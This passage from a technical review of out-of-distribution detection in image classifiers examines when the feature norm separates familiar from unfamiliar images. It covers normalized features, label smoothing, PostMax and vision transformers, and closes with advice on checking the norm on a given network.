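| Normalized features | 60 | 92.6% | 0.974 | 0.887 | 0.911 |
| Normalized features | 350 | 93.4% | 0.960 | 0.897 | 0.904 |

After 60 epochs, the networks with normalized features already detected all three kinds of unfamiliar image better than the ordinary networks did after 350. Extra epochs helped the ordinary networks but did little for the normalized ones. In a ResNet-50, training for 350 epochs instead of 100 lowered the AUROC on house numbers from 0.986 to 0.961, although accuracy rose from 94.1% to 94.6%.

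The improvement was smaller or absent on harder datasets. For a ResNet-18 trained on TinyImageNet for 60 epochs, normalization raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.657 to 0.854. But it lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-100 images from 0.635 to 0.620 and the model's accuracy from 46.5% to 39.9%.

*Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) tested normalized features with a different score, the density of the training features around each image's feature vector. Normalized ResNet-18 networks trained for 60 epochs had a mean AUROC of 0.938 on house numbers, compared with 0.915 for ordinary networks trained for 350 epochs. The standard deviation between runs was also lower, at 0.010 compared with 0.018.

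### Why a gap opens without a reward for length

Draganov and colleagues argued that, under a loss that depends only on angles, every gradient step lengthens a vector, and that common kinds of image get more steps. The same reasoning applies to cross-entropy on normalized features.

To test this explanation, Haas and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-10 training images into four groups by final feature norm and measured how much the feature vectors changed from epoch to epoch. With normalization, the group with the longest vectors changed the most. Without it, all the groups changed by about the same amount over 350 epochs. They suggest that weight updates favor features shared by many images, so an image with common features takes part in more updates. They leave a causal test to later work.

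A loss that depends only on direction can also indirectly favor longer vectors for familiar images. Suppose a feature vector has one entry for a class pattern and one for the background, and a familiar image has the vector (2, 2) while an unfamiliar one has (0.5, 2). To turn the familiar vector towards its class, training can multiply the class entry by four or divide the background entry by four.

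| State of the network | Familiar norm | Unfamiliar norm | Norm gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2.8 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Class entry four times as strong | 8.2 | 2.8 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| Background entry four times as weak | 2.1 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |

The last two networks produce the same directions and differ only in scale, so they have the same normalized loss and rank the two images the same way. The loss doesn't determine the scale, which depends on how far the training steps lengthen the vectors and how strongly weight decay shrinks them. This may be why the experiments ended at such different scales. Many familiar norms were above 20 in the networks of Haas and colleagues, while familiar norms averaged 0.90 in those of Regmi and colleagues.

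Haas and colleagues also attribute the feature norm's poor performance in their ordinary networks to neural collapse. At full collapse, the centred class means have equal lengths, which they argue a network achieves by giving every input a similar norm. Consistent with this, their plots show similar mean norms for CIFAR-10 images, house numbers, scrambled images and random noise after 350 epochs of ordinary training. The theoretical argument is weaker, because collapse places no condition on unfamiliar images. The explanation also implies that the norm should become less useful as collapse progresses, but in the ordinary networks its AUROC was higher after 350 epochs than after 60.

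### Training unfamiliar vectors to be shorter

*BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trains the network directly to produce the gap, without using real unfamiliar images. The method first trains an ordinary classifier until it approaches neural collapse, then measures the average distance of the familiar features from their overall mean. It then imitates unfamiliar features by blending the features of two images from different classes, and trains the network to place these blends closer to the overall mean than the familiar features are.

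Blends of two classes start out closer to the centre than the class means. If two centred class means have length R and the cosine of the angle between them is −1/(C−1), where C is the number of classes, their midpoint has length R√((1 − 1/(C−1))/2), or 0.67R for ten classes.

A small extra classifier learns to sort the blends by distance, and the network drops it after training. Another part of the loss turns the blends away from the classifier's weight vectors. *BootOOD* reports better detection than detectors that leave training unchanged, with no loss of accuracy, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet. The method changes direction as well as distance from the mean, and that distance may differ from the feature norm, so the improvement can't be credited to the norm alone.

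### Label smoothing and mixed images

Some common training recipes keep length in the loss but limit the reward for it. With label smoothing of 0.1 and ten classes, the correct class has a target of 0.91 and each other class has 0.01. If the correct class's logit exceeds all the others by a margin m, the loss is

log(e^m + 9) − 0.91m

The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin m is p − 0.91, where p is the softmax probability of the correct class. The loss is therefore lowest when p = 0.91, where m = log 91, or about 4.51. With ordinary targets, the derivative is p − 1, which is always negative, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

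| Margin | Loss with ordinary targets | Loss with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.797 | 0.977 |
| 4.51 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| 9 | 0.001 | 0.811 |
| 20 | 0.00000002 | 1.800 |

Under equal spacing, a margin of 4.51 corresponds to a logit scale of 4.06, about half the 8.3 that the simplified model of weight decay gave for ordinary targets and a combined decay of 0.001.

The optimum limits the logits of familiar images but not their feature norms, since a long feature vector with short weight vectors can give the same logits. It also doesn't constrain unfamiliar images. If familiar logits stop growing and unfamiliar ones don't, the gap between them narrows. The ranking can still improve if the familiar scores also cluster around the optimum.

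For a MixUp blend of 70% cat and 30% dog, the loss is lowest when the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. The other classes have targets of zero, so their logits can fall without limit. But the network can't lower the loss by scaling up all its logits at once. If the cat and dog logits are 8.85 and 8 and the others are zero, doubling them all raises the loss from 0.61 to 0.68, because the predicted probability of cat is then above its 70% target.

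These limits may explain why Krumpl and colleagues found shorter vectors for familiar inputs under recipes of this kind. Detection got worse under those recipes, but label smoothing improved it in the small network of Vaze and colleagues, so the effect on detection depends on the setting.

### Networks in which unfamiliar vectors are longer

Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, found a reversed gap in large, modern pretrained ImageNet classifiers, including leading transformers and convolutional networks. Images of unknown classes had longer feature vectors than images of known ones, so a detector that treats long vectors as familiar makes systematic errors with such networks.

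Their detector, PostMax, divides the largest logit by the feature norm. If the classifier has no bias, the result is the length of the class's weight vector times the cosine between that vector and the feature. Suppose all weight vectors have length 1. A known image has a feature norm of 20 and a cosine of 0.5, and an unknown image has a feature norm of 40 and a cosine of 0.3. Their largest logits are 10 and 12, so MLS ranks the unknown image as more familiar. After the division, the scores are 0.5 and 0.3, so the known image correctly ranks as more familiar.

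PostMax then fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a curve for describing extreme values, to the divided logits of correctly classified training images, and uses the curve to turn each score into a probability. This makes a threshold easier to choose but can't reverse the order of two images, so any improvement in AUROC must come almost entirely from the division. Cruz and colleagues report statistically significant improvements in AUROC and FPR95.

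Dividing by the norm can also hurt because the divided score, like the NECO ratio, misses short vectors that point in a familiar direction. The division helps only where the norm is misleading or uninformative.

#### Possible causes of the reversal

*COSTARR* notes that Cruz and colleagues reported the reversed norms but did not convincingly explain why PostMax succeeds. The paper suggests that dividing by the norm restores a little of the information that the classifier's weights suppress.

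One possible cause is the part of the feature vector outside the class subspace. The squared norm is the sum of the squared lengths of the parts inside and outside that subspace. For both networks in the table, familiar images have a longer part inside the subspace and a shorter part outside it than unfamiliar images do.

| Network | Image | Inside part | Outside part | Feature norm | Inside part ÷ norm |
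|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Familiar | 10 | 1 | 10.0 | 0.995 |
| A | Unfamiliar | 6 | 3 | 6.7 | 0.894 |
| B | Familiar | 10 | 8 | 12.8 | 0.781 |
| B | Unfamiliar | 7 | 14 | 15.7 | 0.447 |

Network A has the usual norm gap and network B has a reversed one. The last column ranks the images correctly for both networks, which suggests why dividing by the norm could work in a network like B.

Pretraining could produce networks like B. A network pretrained on a broad collection of images learns features for many things outside its final list of classes, and an unfamiliar image can activate these features strongly. Some of the unknown classes may also have been in the pretraining data, as Vaze and colleagues noted for their vision transformer.

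The architecture may also affect the gap, because many vision transformers apply layer normalization just before the classifier. This sets the mean of each image's feature entries to 0 and their standard deviation to 1, so every vector with 768 entries has a length of √768, about 27.7. Weak activation alone therefore no longer produces a short vector. Learned gains and offsets then change the entries by different amounts, so the final norm depends on which entries are large. The gap can reverse if the entries that are large for unfamiliar images also have large gains.

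In *Mahalanobis++*, some natural photographs from outside the training classes were exceptions and had longer feature vectors than familiar images, so the direction of the gap also depends on the network and the images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the best detectors on fine-tuned vision transformers were mostly those that measure the part of a feature vector that a few main directions can't reconstruct. These detectors treat an image as unfamiliar when that part is long, whereas the feature norm score treats a long feature vector as a sign of familiarity. Other kinds of detector did best on convolutional networks.

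Label smoothing combined with PostMax has given mixed results. *SmoothOperator* (2026) adapts label smoothing to open-set recognition with very similar classes. Adding it to a baseline changed PostMax's results by between −0.4% and +1.7% across 12 comparisons, with four of the changes negative. With SpHOR, a different training method, results improved in all 12 comparisons, by 0.1% to 1.3%.

### Networks trained on one narrow domain

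Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, trained ResNet-50 networks on eight single-domain datasets, including satellite images, tissue samples and yoga poses. They found that, at the usual threshold, such networks can accept more than half of the images from completely different domains as familiar.

Their explanation is that training and weight decay suppress features that capture the general appearance shared by all the training classes, because those features don't help classification. In six of the eight datasets, the features effectively used about as many of the 2,048 dimensions as there were classes.

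The outside part of the feature vector was longer on average for unfamiliar images in 38 of 40 comparisons, but the difference was too small to affect the usual scores. For example, suppose the inside part has length 10 for both groups, and the outside part has length 0.1 for familiar images and 0.3 for unfamiliar ones. The total norms are then 10.0005 and 10.0045, and ordinary variation in the inside part would hide that difference. Yang and colleagues did not compare total norms, so their results concern the outside part rather than the norm gap.

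A norm gap can be useful even when the training domain is narrow. Haas and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on German traffic signs for 60 epochs and tested how well the total feature norm separated the signs from other images. Without normalization, the AUROC was 0.505 on house numbers, 0.494 on TinyImageNet and 0.457 on CIFAR-100. The last value is slightly below chance, so the CIFAR-100 images tended to have longer feature vectors than the traffic signs. With normalized features, the AUROCs rose to 0.956, 0.948 and 0.936, while accuracy fell from 84.7% to 82.8%.

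Starting from a broadly pretrained network doesn't prevent the problem either. Yang and colleagues took DINOv2, which was trained without labels on varied images, and trained it further on single-domain data. As this training continued, the features occupied fewer dimensions and FPR95 generally rose. Without the extra training, DINOv2 accepted as familiar only 1.1% of images from other domains, but 81.2% of images of new classes from the same domain.

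To keep the useful features, Yang and colleagues trained each ResNet-50 to do its ordinary task and also to predict the part of DINOv2's features that doesn't distinguish the classes. This lowered the average FPR95 on images from other domains by 11 to 13 points for three detectors that use distances in feature space.

### Checking the norm on a particular network

Before using the feature norm as a score, researchers should plot its distribution for familiar and unfamiliar images on their own network. The familiar images should come from a test set, because the features of training images may have collapsed more tightly. The unfamiliar images should include both similar new classes and very different pictures, with a separate curve for each kind. An AUROC of 0.90 on one kind and 0.45 on the other averages to 0.675, which hides the reversal on the second kind.

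Norm measurements must use the same vector as the score. In a network trained with normalized features, that is the vector before normalization. In a transformer with layer normalization before the classifier, the norms before and after that layer can behave differently, so plotting both is useful.

An AUROC close to 0.5 is hard to interpret with few images. With 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar images, an uninformative score will usually have an AUROC between 0.42 and 0.58. With 1,000 of each, the range narrows to about 0.475 to 0.525. A value clearly below 0.5 means the gap is reversed for that kind of unfamiliar image. Flipping the sign of the score would then improve detection of those images but worsen it for any kind with the usual gap.

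The plots should cover several checkpoints, including one before and one after each large cut in the learning rate. They should show the mean norm gap beside the AUROC and FPR95 at each checkpoint, and the threshold has to be reset each time.

Plotting the largest logit and the largest cosine for the same images helps to choose a score. If the cosine separates familiar from unfamiliar images and the norm doesn't, dividing the logit by the norm, as PostMax does, is a reasonable choice. If both separate them, MLS uses both. The final result should be reported on different images from those used to choose the score.
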